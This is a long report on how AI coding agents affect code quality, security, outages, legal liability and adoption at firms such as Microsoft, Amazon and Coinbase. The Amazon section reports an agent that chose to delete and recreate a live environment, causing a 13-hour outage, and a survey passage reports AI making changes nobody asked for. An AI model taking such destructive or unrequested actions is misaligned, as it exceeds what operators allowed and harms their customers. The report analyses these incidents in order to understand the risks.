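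Some faults stay in the code for a long time. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 commits labelled with an AI tool, from projects active between January 2024 and March 2026. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues remained in the latest version of the project. Nearly nine in ten issues were code smells, signs of poor structure that make code harder to change but don't necessarily break anything.

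Others did cause failures. In an Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program failed with an error until a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. Liu and colleagues tracked only AI-labelled commits, so their 22.7% can't be used to tell whether faults that people introduce disappear any sooner.

Two studies of earlier agents found that their merged code did not generally do worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days after the merge. Developers reverted 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, while three other agents were close to the human rate. The study counted revert-style commits to the file that each change edited most, so some of those commits may have undone a different change.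 *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with as many human ones in Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than the human ones, and sometimes less likely.

Neither study can rule out that people gave those agents easier work. The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement. Xia and Miller found a clear difference only in bug fixes, and their estimate for reverts was too uncertain to interpret. The company that doubled its output had many more bug fixes, but its reverts stayed flat. A firm that tracks only its revert rate could miss most of the extra repair work.

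### An experiment and a survey

In the studies of real projects, developers chose when to use AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned those solutions to new developers to extend without AI.

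The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the solution they received had been written with AI. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for AI users, so on this evidence they saved time without making the next developer's work harder.

The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so developers were still shaping most of the code themselves. It also involved only one round of further work on a fairly small program, so debt that builds up over twenty changes would not show up. Errors did build up when Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through chains of 20 requests.

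Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in summer 2025 for its report *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Teams that used AI more delivered software faster, but more of their releases failed or needed unplanned repairs. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show that AI caused either result. The additional failures and repairs do fit with the finding that agents' code needs more correction.

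### Security flaws in AI code and human code

Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects with versions that AI models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, they triggered more security warnings, and more severe ones, than the human versions. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can let an attacker in, the human versions had more high-severity memory faults.

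Code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still triggered security warnings on about a third of 600 test tasks. Improta and colleagues chose those tasks because they tend to go wrong, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The test also suits chatbots better than agents, because the model gets only a short description and can't look for safeguards elsewhere in a project.

In real projects, the results depend on the period and the measure. Kraishan found patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people, which leaves more room for a mistake. Xia and Miller studied a later sample with a more thorough scanner than Kraishan's list of text patterns. They found that agents' code had 1.14 times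 as many security warnings per changed line as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Neither tool can confirm that an attacker could exploit what it flags.

Part of the security risk from coding agents comes from the code already in the repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it contained a known kind of flaw. They prepared 20 such pairs from five widely used C and C++ projects and tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower.

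When agents built a separate web application beside unrelated ones, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 points on average. The 20 pairs also come from places where developers had already made a dangerous mistake, so the 35-point figure applies to hard cases.

Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws, while warning them to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. Firms that build a harness around consistency, as OpenAI's team did, therefore face a problem, because a rule that keeps code uniform can also spread a flaw. When asked to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so a separate security check after the code is written would catch many of these flaws, but far from all.

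### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI also finds old flaws, including flaws in code that people wrote. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other organisations' software. According to a November 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent reports, or maintainers may have fixed them without anyone updating the ledger.

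A maintainer has to confirm that each flaw is real, change the code without breaking anything else, and release the result. At one hour each, just confirming the 4,866 reports would take a full-time engineer more than two and a half years. Repair is the bottleneck here, as code review was for the extra pull requests. Before a firm runs an AI scanner on its own code, it should decide who will have time to act on the findings.

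### Amazon's outages and the disputed causes

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to calculate costs. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon called the interruption very limited and blamed "misconfigured access controls", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. GeekWire adds that Amazon acknowledged a disruption to one service in one region.

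Both accounts can be true, because the agent may have chosen a destructive step that its permissions allowed. Either way, it couldn't have caused this outage without permission to delete a live system.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting about those incidents. The Financial Times said it had seen both versions. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

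Amazon denied introducing any such rule. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

By Amazon's own account, AI contributed to at least one outage without writing any faulty code. No public evidence shows that AI-written code brought the store down. The incident also shows that outdated documentation can be an operational risk, because an AI tool may treat as current an old page that people who know the system may ignore.

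Less dramatic faults can also go unnoticed for some time. Orosz found that text entered on Anthropic's claude.ai page disappeared if the user started typing before the page had finished loading. The fault affected every paying customer, and a person trying the page once would probably have noticed it. Anthropic fixed it within three days of Orosz's public complaint. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but nobody has shown that it caused this fault.

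### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures within about a week in November 2026, which prompted speculation about AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failed server upgrade and said AI did not cause it. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also concludes that the outages were probably unconnected.

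AI may have contributed indirectly to some failures. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and a rushed patch can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. As AI tools find more flaws, a firm's risk of outages can therefore rise even if AI agents wrote none of its code.

### Why agents struggle with legacy code

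An agent can read every line of an old system and still lack information it needs. For example, an accounts department might have for years given overseas charities a tax number made up of nine zeros, without any document or test recording the practice. If an agent then added a sensible check on tax numbers, the system would reject those charities' numbers, and every test would still pass. An engineer who had worked there for ten years might remember the zeros. Itaú's agents broke undocumented behaviour in the same way.

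Old systems often have few tests, so agents lose their main way of finding their mistakes. These systems also contain the kind of insecure code that agents copied in the study by Sun and colleagues. Even at the company that doubled its output, the gain in older repositories was too small to distinguish from zero.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, describes a test on 15 private code bases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defence. Each was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines, mostly in the older languages Ada, C++ and COBOL. Two widely used coding agents, working without extra instructions, used the firm's own components in 55% to 59% of tasks. In the rest, they invented a component or used a public one when the firm already had its own. A public date library may work but lack the corrections a bank has made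 to its own library over 15 years to handle its holidays.

DesignVerse, the start-up that ran the test, sells a product meant to fix the problem it tested for. Its system, which looks up relevant code and business documents before each step, used the firm's components 92% of the time. It also ran on a different model, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra information. The figures for the ordinary agents are more useful, although DesignVerse chose the tasks and did not name the agents.

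### Whether agents can pay the debt down

Supporters of wide delegation reply that agents make both repairs and new code cheap. Suppose merging the three copies of the tax-number check into one would take $600 of a developer's time and save $100 a year. The work would take six years to pay for itself, so the team never does it. If an agent does it for $20 and checking the result takes $100 of a person's time, it pays for itself in about 14 months. A code base may contain hundreds of small repairs like this.

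Some evidence suggests that AI can help clean up code. OpenAI's team already runs such a clean-up on a schedule. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Copilot wrote a command that an attacker might have hijacked, and a developer later removed the risk with Copilot's help. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them. Participants said AI helped them restructure code and improve tests, but also made changes nobody had asked for, which led to rework.

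Teams may not repair code even when repairs are cheap. In the Cursor study, code complexity stayed high for the six months after adoption, and it kept climbing in the projects that adopted agents. Those teams used older models, and probably few of them scheduled clean-up. But someone still has to choose clean-up over the next feature, and a team under pressure to ship will keep postponing it.

Some of the debt is also the team's lack of understanding of its code. The most common concern in Jahan and colleagues' survey, shared by 73% of respondents, was harm to collaboration, learning and skills. An agent can tidy a file that nobody on the team understands, but the team still won't understand it. This matters most when the agent's repair fails and a person has to take over.

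Legacy code has the most technical debt, and cleaning it up is also riskier because, without tests, nobody can tell whether a change altered what the program does. A safer order is to have agents first write tests that record the system's present behaviour. Somebody from the accounts department then goes through the odd results, such as the charities with nine zeros, and says which are rules and which are mistakes. The agent starts restructuring only after that. The tests would cost little to write, and most of the expense would be the accounts department's time.

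## Who is legally responsible when the code fails

A firm is legally responsible for the software it ships, whether the faulty line came from an employee, a contractor, a free library or an AI agent. It is usually responsible for its engineers' mistakes at work too, so the engineer who approved the change is more likely to face criticism at work than a lawsuit.

This rule alone gives a firm no reason to avoid agents, because it would carry the same liability for code written by hand. Liability changes the expected-loss term in the break-even rule only if it differs between the two. That difference depends on which law applies, what the firm has promised in its contracts, and who else will pay.

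### Software as a product in the EU

The EU is about to replace its 1985 product liability rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive. The directive counts software as a product whether customers install it, reach it through the cloud or rent it as a service. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some guides still give 9 December, the date in the first printing, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.

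Liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault. Suppose a firm sells an app that controls home heating, and a faulty update lets the pipes freeze and flood a customer's house. The customer has to show that the app was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the flood. The firm can't avoid liability by proving that two engineers read every line of the update, so careful review saves it money only by preventing such damage.

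The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. A firm that delegates all its coding therefore remains the manufacturer. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which matters to firms that build their own tools with agents. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tells small Austrian businesses that using software internally doesn't make them manufacturers. That is right for a program they bought, but a firm that puts its own program into service may be a manufacturer. The practical risk is small because internal tools such as accounting software rarely injure anyone.

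The Directive exempts free software that people publish outside any business. If a firm builds such a library into its product, the firm, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for the library's defects. If an agent adds a dozen of these libraries to the product to finish a task, the firm is liable for their defects too.

The flooded customer would find it harder to hold the agent's vendor liable. Makers of defective components are liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. But the Directive's preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from what counts as a product, and a vendor could argue that its agent supplied only that. The vendor could also blame a careless prompt, using the defence for component makers who followed the product manufacturer's instructions. No court has yet heard either argument.

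### Losses the Directive covers

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive | Usual route if not |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | |
| A flooded home, or a ruined laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes | |
| Family photos that an update erased | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | |
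| Work files that an update erased | No | Contract |
| Sales that a customer lost during an outage | No | Contract |
| Leaked tax numbers | No | Data protection law |

The Directive therefore has little effect on a company that sells to other businesses. If the company's payment system fails and costs customers $5 million, the Directive doesn't cover the loss because it is purely financial, so the customers must rely on their contracts.

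If tax numbers from the form leak to the marketing firm, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies at least to those of sole traders, which are personal data. Under this law, the care a firm took does matter. In December 2023, after hackers had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. A firm that let an agent's change through without checking where the new column's data went would struggle to prove that.

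### Proof and records

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the firm to hand over relevant evidence, including new documents that explain existing ones. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the damage is typical of a proven defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

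Courts also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs somebody who can explain what the program did. Most reviewers in the LeadDev survey understood the intent of AI-generated code without knowing every detail, so they could struggle to give that explanation in court.

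Specifications, test results and agents' logs can fill part of that gap, but the other side may ask for them and they can help its case too. A log showing that an engineer told the agent to carry on after it warned about frozen pipes would be hard to explain away.

A firm can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the firm itself knew. AI reviewers may narrow this defence, because a firm can hardly argue that nobody could have found a fault that a $3 AI review would have caught.

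### Updates and the ten-year limit

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a firm that stops patching its heating app is liable for the damage that follows. The firm owes the full amount even if a hacker exploited the security hole, though a court can reduce it if the customer neglected to install a patch.

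Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. No contract can shorten that period or cap the sum owed to an injured person. An update counts as a new product if it changes what the product does in an unforeseen way and makes it more dangerous, and the ten years then start again. A team whose agents ship large features every week could restart the period often. Such an update could also bring a program first sold in 2020 under the new rules. Developers may have to explain code that was written ten years earlier and that nobody read at the time.

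### Which countries are ready

A directive binds governments, which have to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also close to adoption.

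Other states will be late in putting the directive into national law. Sweden's new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, under a proposal that a parliamentary committee backed in November (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). On 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Until a state passes its new law, customers there generally have to sue under the old one, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties.

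The national versions also differ. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany's and most others keep it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden proposed softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face to use the presumption, which may make it easier to use. A firm selling across the EU would do well to plan for the strictest version.

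### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers hardware and software that connect to another device or a network, which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as a broad category. The Act covers the heating app but generally not an ordinary website such as the one with the tax-number form. The Product Liability Directive, however, covers software that people use online.

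Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. The reports go through one shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Previously, companies disclosed flaws mainly through voluntary sharing (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues 2026, *Get Ready*).

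A firm must report a flaw only once it knows the flaw is being exploited, so it doesn't have to report every possible flaw its AI scanner lists. But a team that has never read the affected code will struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, keep technical documentation, list the components they use and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A breach may also count as breaking a mandatory safety rule, which can lead a court in a civil case to presume a defect.

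### The United States

American law leaves more to contracts. Sellers can disclaim most implied promises about quality and limit what a business customer may recover, and courts usually enforce the limits. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug that Timberline already knew about made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000, Washington's supreme court upheld a licence clause that limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

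Under the economic loss rule, a business that has lost only money must generally rely on its contract, while a person injured by a careless manufacturer can sue for negligence. The details vary from state to state. Together, the two rules protect sellers of payment systems and customer forms far better than makers of medical pumps, because a faulty pump can injure someone.

A contract's cap on liability often doesn't cover gross negligence, meaning serious carelessness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, based on its allegation that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly. A customer could more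 easily make that kind of allegation against a firm that lets AI agents change critical systems without independent tests.

A cap on liability can make it worthwhile for a firm to delegate work that it otherwise would not. Delegating the change to the payment system lost $110 on average because a failure would cost $5 million. If contracts limited the firm's loss to $2 million, the expected loss from failure would fall from $500 to $200, and delegating the change would gain $190 on average. The code would be just as likely to fail, and customers would bear the other $3 million if it did.

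### Who pays after a failure

Suppose the company has 200 business customers, each paying $10,000 a year, and its contracts cap what it owes each one at a year's fees. A failure that hits them all could cost it $2 million. AI vendors commonly limit their own liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the company's ten engineers each use $1,000 of tokens a month, the most it could recover from its vendor under such a limit is $120,000, or 6% of the $2 million.

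A firm whose AI-written code fails would probably recover nothing from the AI vendor, because vendors' terms usually make the customer responsible for checking the output and exclude lost profits. Many large buyers demand a higher liability cap for data breaches, and a firm that agrees to one widens the gap between what it may owe its customers and what it can recover from the vendor. In practice the firm bears the loss unless an insurer covers it.

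Vendors accept more responsibility for copyright claims. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over code from Copilot and to pay any damages, provided the customers had kept Copilot's filters on. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises. But terms of this kind often exclude code that the customer has altered or combined with other material, and developers routinely do both.

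Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that took effect in January 2026 and exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader clause for professional and directors' cover that excludes any use of AI. It is unclear how courts would apply such clauses to an ordinary program written by an AI agent. A firm that delegates most of its coding to AI should ask its insurer in writing, before a claim arises, whether its policies cover that code.

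*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release from the insurance trade, warns that Germany's new product liability law can also leave businesses with risks their existing policies don't cover. Brokers gain from such warnings, but the law firm Reed Smith also advises companies to check their cover for software, lost data and psychological injury.

### Copyright in code that no person wrote

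American copyright protects only what a human author created. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. A person can still own the copyright in the parts they wrote or changed, and in a creative selection or arrangement of the rest. European law similarly requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation.

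Much of the code that agents wrote for OpenAI's team may therefore have no copyright owner. Itaú's engineer wrote detailed specifications, and copyright can protect those as text even if it doesn't protect the code that agents produced from them.

Whether copyright covers AI-written code makes little difference to a company that runs its software on its own servers, because outsiders never see the code and trade secret law still forbids stealing it. It matters more to a firm that gives its code to others. A competitor could copy the unprotected parts of a published program, and an open-source licence that requires users to share their changes may not bind anyone if nobody owns the copyright. A contractor who promises a client full ownership of the code may have no copyright to transfer.

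### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

In some fields a firm has to show the regulator how it made and tested the code before it can sell the product. Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. A program whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for one whose failure would be minor. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the strictest level, if a warning sounds when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, the tests must show that changing either condition alone stops the warning.

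The standard doesn't forbid an agent to write the code, and people needn't qualify the agent as a tool if they verify its output in the usual way. They must qualify it if it replaces a verification step, but a language model is difficult to qualify because its answers can vary from one run to the next. At the strictest level, much of the verification must also be independent, which the standard defines as done by a person other than the developer or by a tool that does the equivalent. A second copy of the model that wrote the code is unlikely to count as independent.

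Carmakers use a comparable standard, ISO 26262, and medical device makers use IEC 62304. The medical standard classes software without adequate development records as "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer must specify what such a component has to do and assess how its failure could harm a patient. A firm's own code could fall into this category if the firm deleted its agents' specifications and test records.

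These rules limit the saving from faster coding more than they limit delegation. If a change costs $800 to write and $4,000 to verify and document, an agent that wrote the code for free would save a sixth of the total. If it also drafted test cases and tracing records, and this cut the cost of verification and documentation by a quarter, it would save another $1,000. People would still have to check the drafts, but comparing a tracing record with the code is easier than judging a whole design.

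### Whether liability deters delegation

The Federation of German Industries says the new European rules tilt the system against manufacturers and invite abusive lawsuits, according to an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, 2026). The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, also expressed concern about the costs to manufacturers, especially of components. These complaints may well be justified, but they are not a reason to write software by hand, because the rules apply to hand-written software too.

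The heating app is an example of when liability does affect the choice. Suppose a flood costs $1 million in claims, and a hand-written update has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Under a no-fault rule, that update's expected cost to the firm is $200. Under a fault-based rule, suppose the firm loses 40% of cases when an engineer has read the code and 70% when nobody has. The table compares an unread agent-written update with the hand-written one.

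| Floods per 10,000 agent-written updates | Extra cost under a no-fault rule | Extra cost under a fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | −$10 |
| 2 | $0 | $60 |
| 3 | $100 | $130 |

When the two versions are equally safe, the no-fault rule favours neither, while the fault rule penalises the firm for being unable to show care. The Directive may therefore discourage unread code less than older fault rules did, and it gives a larger reward to a firm whose agents are safer than its engineers. In practice the presumptions reduce this difference, because a firm that can't explain its code will lose some cases it should have won.

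Insurance and copyright can make it more expensive to delegate code to AI, even when the code is just as safe and the firm can prove it took care. An insurance policy that excludes AI may not cover the flood if an agent wrote the update. The expected cost is still only $200, but a small company that can't pay a $1 million claim has good reason to write the update by hand or find another insurer.

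Liability also grows with the number of changes. A firm that uses agents to ship three times as many updates, each as safe as before, faces three times the expected claims, or $600 instead of $200. Each extra update is worth releasing only if it brings in more than its development cost plus $200. An update that fixes a known danger easily passes that test, but a new colour scheme might not.

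## Why organisations adopt at different speeds

Firms that face the same token prices, models and liability rules can still make opposite choices about delegation, partly because their work differs. A bank, for example, has more payment code than a start-up. But engineers at the same company, with access to the same tools, also differ widely in whether they use agents at all, and a study at Microsoft shows how those differences spread.

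### Microsoft's rollout

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two AI agents that run from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. All of them could use Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, but only certain divisions and individuals had access to Anthropic's Claude Code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) analyses logs from tens of thousands of these engineers between 5 January and 29 April. Because the researchers knew everyone who had access to Copilot CLI, they could identify the engineers who never tried it, which studies of public GitHub projects can't do.

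The study looked separately at which engineers tried Copilot CLI and which kept using it. Engineers "stayed" if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. Each row of the table compares a group of engineers with the group at the bottom of the same scale, such as those with no colleagues using the tool.

| Engineer's situation | Change in odds of trying | Change in odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
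| Over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager use it | +216% | +66% |
| Their own manager uses it | +82% | +22% |
| Opened two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |
| Used Copilot in their code editor on 60 or more days before the rollout | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 1% of engineers with no such colleagues try the tool for the first time in a given week. Odds 216% higher would mean that about 3% of engineers with such colleagues do. If that gap lasted ten weeks, about 10% of the first group would have tried the tool, against 27% of the second. Two similar firms could therefore end up with very different adoption rates because one happened to start with more enthusiasts.

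Murphy-Hill et al. can't be sure that colleagues' use of the tool caused the difference in adoption. Similar people often work together, and a manager who uses the tool may also be telling the team to use it. They conclude that continued use depended more on how much an engineer codes than on seniority or length of service. Colleagues' use was also linked to continued use, and its estimate was the largest of the factors measured. People who already used Copilot in their editor were quick to try the new tool but somewhat more likely to drop it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

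To measure the effect on output, the researchers took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had recently been merging code. They used a method called a synthetic control to estimate how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the agents. They modelled how, over the previous 15 months, the adopters' daily output had moved with that of ten groups of engineers who never used either tool, then used those groups' later output to predict the adopters'. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%.

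As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with a range that included zero, so adopters weren't already pulling ahead that autumn. This doesn't rule out something that affected only the adopters in January, such as a product launch. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so the researchers found no clear sign of fading, but four months is a short time to look for one.

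The 24% applies to people who started in the first week, probably the keenest in the company, and a firm shouldn't expect as much from engineers who join because they have to. It also measures pull requests, which rose by a similar amount across Chen and Stratton's 718 firms without a significant rise in finished work. All three researchers acknowledge that Microsoft employs them and sells Copilot.

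A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Some of that difference surely arises because engineers merge more pull requests and have more reasons to use an agent in weeks when they code more.

### Mandates and their side effects

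Many managers have ordered staff to use AI rather than wait for habits to spread. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor in 2025, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard that it might take several quarters to get every engineer using them. He posted a message telling them all to start by the end of the week. "I mandated it," he said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers who missed the deadline had to explain themselves to Armstrong on a Saturday, and that he dismissed those without a good reason. AI was then generating 33% of the company's new code, and he wanted 50% by the end of September.

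Coinbase's order got people to sign up for AI tools, but signing up takes only an afternoon, and the order's other effects are harder to judge. In May 2026 the company laid off 14% of its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wanted fewer layers of management and said AI had greatly shortened the time engineers needed to ship work. Engineers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs partly because of AI have a reason to be seen using it, whether or not it helps.

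Pressure can also stop developers from learning to use the tool well enough to benefit from it. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 54 developers, in 27 pairs, at a large software company. The two developers in each pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one had used Copilot on far more days than the other. The typical frequent user had used it on 33 days in eight weeks, and the typical infrequent user on 5.5. Frequent users tended to treat the tool as a colleague and to try again when it failed. One infrequent user had an agent change 15 files, got errors, and went back to doing the job by hand. A teammate with similar trouble learned to explain the problem to the tool at more length, including what had already failed.

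Many of the developers said that managers expected faster work because the tools existed, so deadlines got tighter and left no time to learn the tools. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox". If learning to use an agent well takes 40 hours and then saves four hours a week, an engineer recovers the time in ten weeks. But if the manager raises the weekly target on the first day, the engineer can't spare the 40 hours and keeps working the old way, and the manager sees no return on the licences.

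The developers found demonstrations on their own team's tasks more useful than general training, and they valued having time set aside for learning. One colleague had shown the team, step by step, how to get an agent to build a type of screen component they made constantly. These accounts come from interviews at one company that strongly promotes AI, so they can't show how much demonstrations or learning time raise output. But they fit the Microsoft logs, in which people took up the tool when colleagues near them used it.

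Workers elsewhere describe the same strain. One participant in *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of developer burnout, said everything related to AI had become a top-priority emergency. Other participants spent more time correcting text and tests that colleagues had pasted from an AI tool.

Another problem with usage targets is that tokens cost money. Orosz reports from a manager at Meta that token use counts in performance reviews there. High use helps an engineer who already has strong results, and low use makes weak results look worse. Fortune reported in April, as quoted by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, that Meta's staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the heaviest user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, 281 billion tokens would cost $1.4 million, or about $140,000 if nearly all of them were cached text at a tenth of the price. The token count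 doesn't measure what the company got for that money.

Engineers call this behaviour "tokenmaxxing". *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down its internal leaderboard of AI use because of it and revised its guidance for software engineers in October. The company now wants engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers, according to *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026). By then, other firms had moved to spending caps.

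Uber counted pull requests, a measure closer to output, but still had trouble interpreting the results. Engineers there who used agents on at least 20 days a month opened 52% more pull requests than those who used AI less. Orosz notes that by the time this figure reached the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, it had become a claim about productivity, and Khosrowshahi could imagine adding agents instead of engineers in about five years. The Microsoft figures are a reason for caution, since engineers who were already opening more pull requests were also more likely to adopt the tool and keep using it.

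Targets can work. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests did so in ten months, apparently without gaming the count. It gave its developers a year and unlimited AI use, while Coinbase gave its developers a week.

### Start-ups and large firms

LeadDev suggests that the smallest companies in its survey rely on AI more because they more often write new programs than change old ones. A bank may be right to move slowly with its oldest systems. Organisations also have different customs for checking code. In the same survey, 57% required a person to review all AI-generated code, a rule that a three-person start-up can drop quickly.

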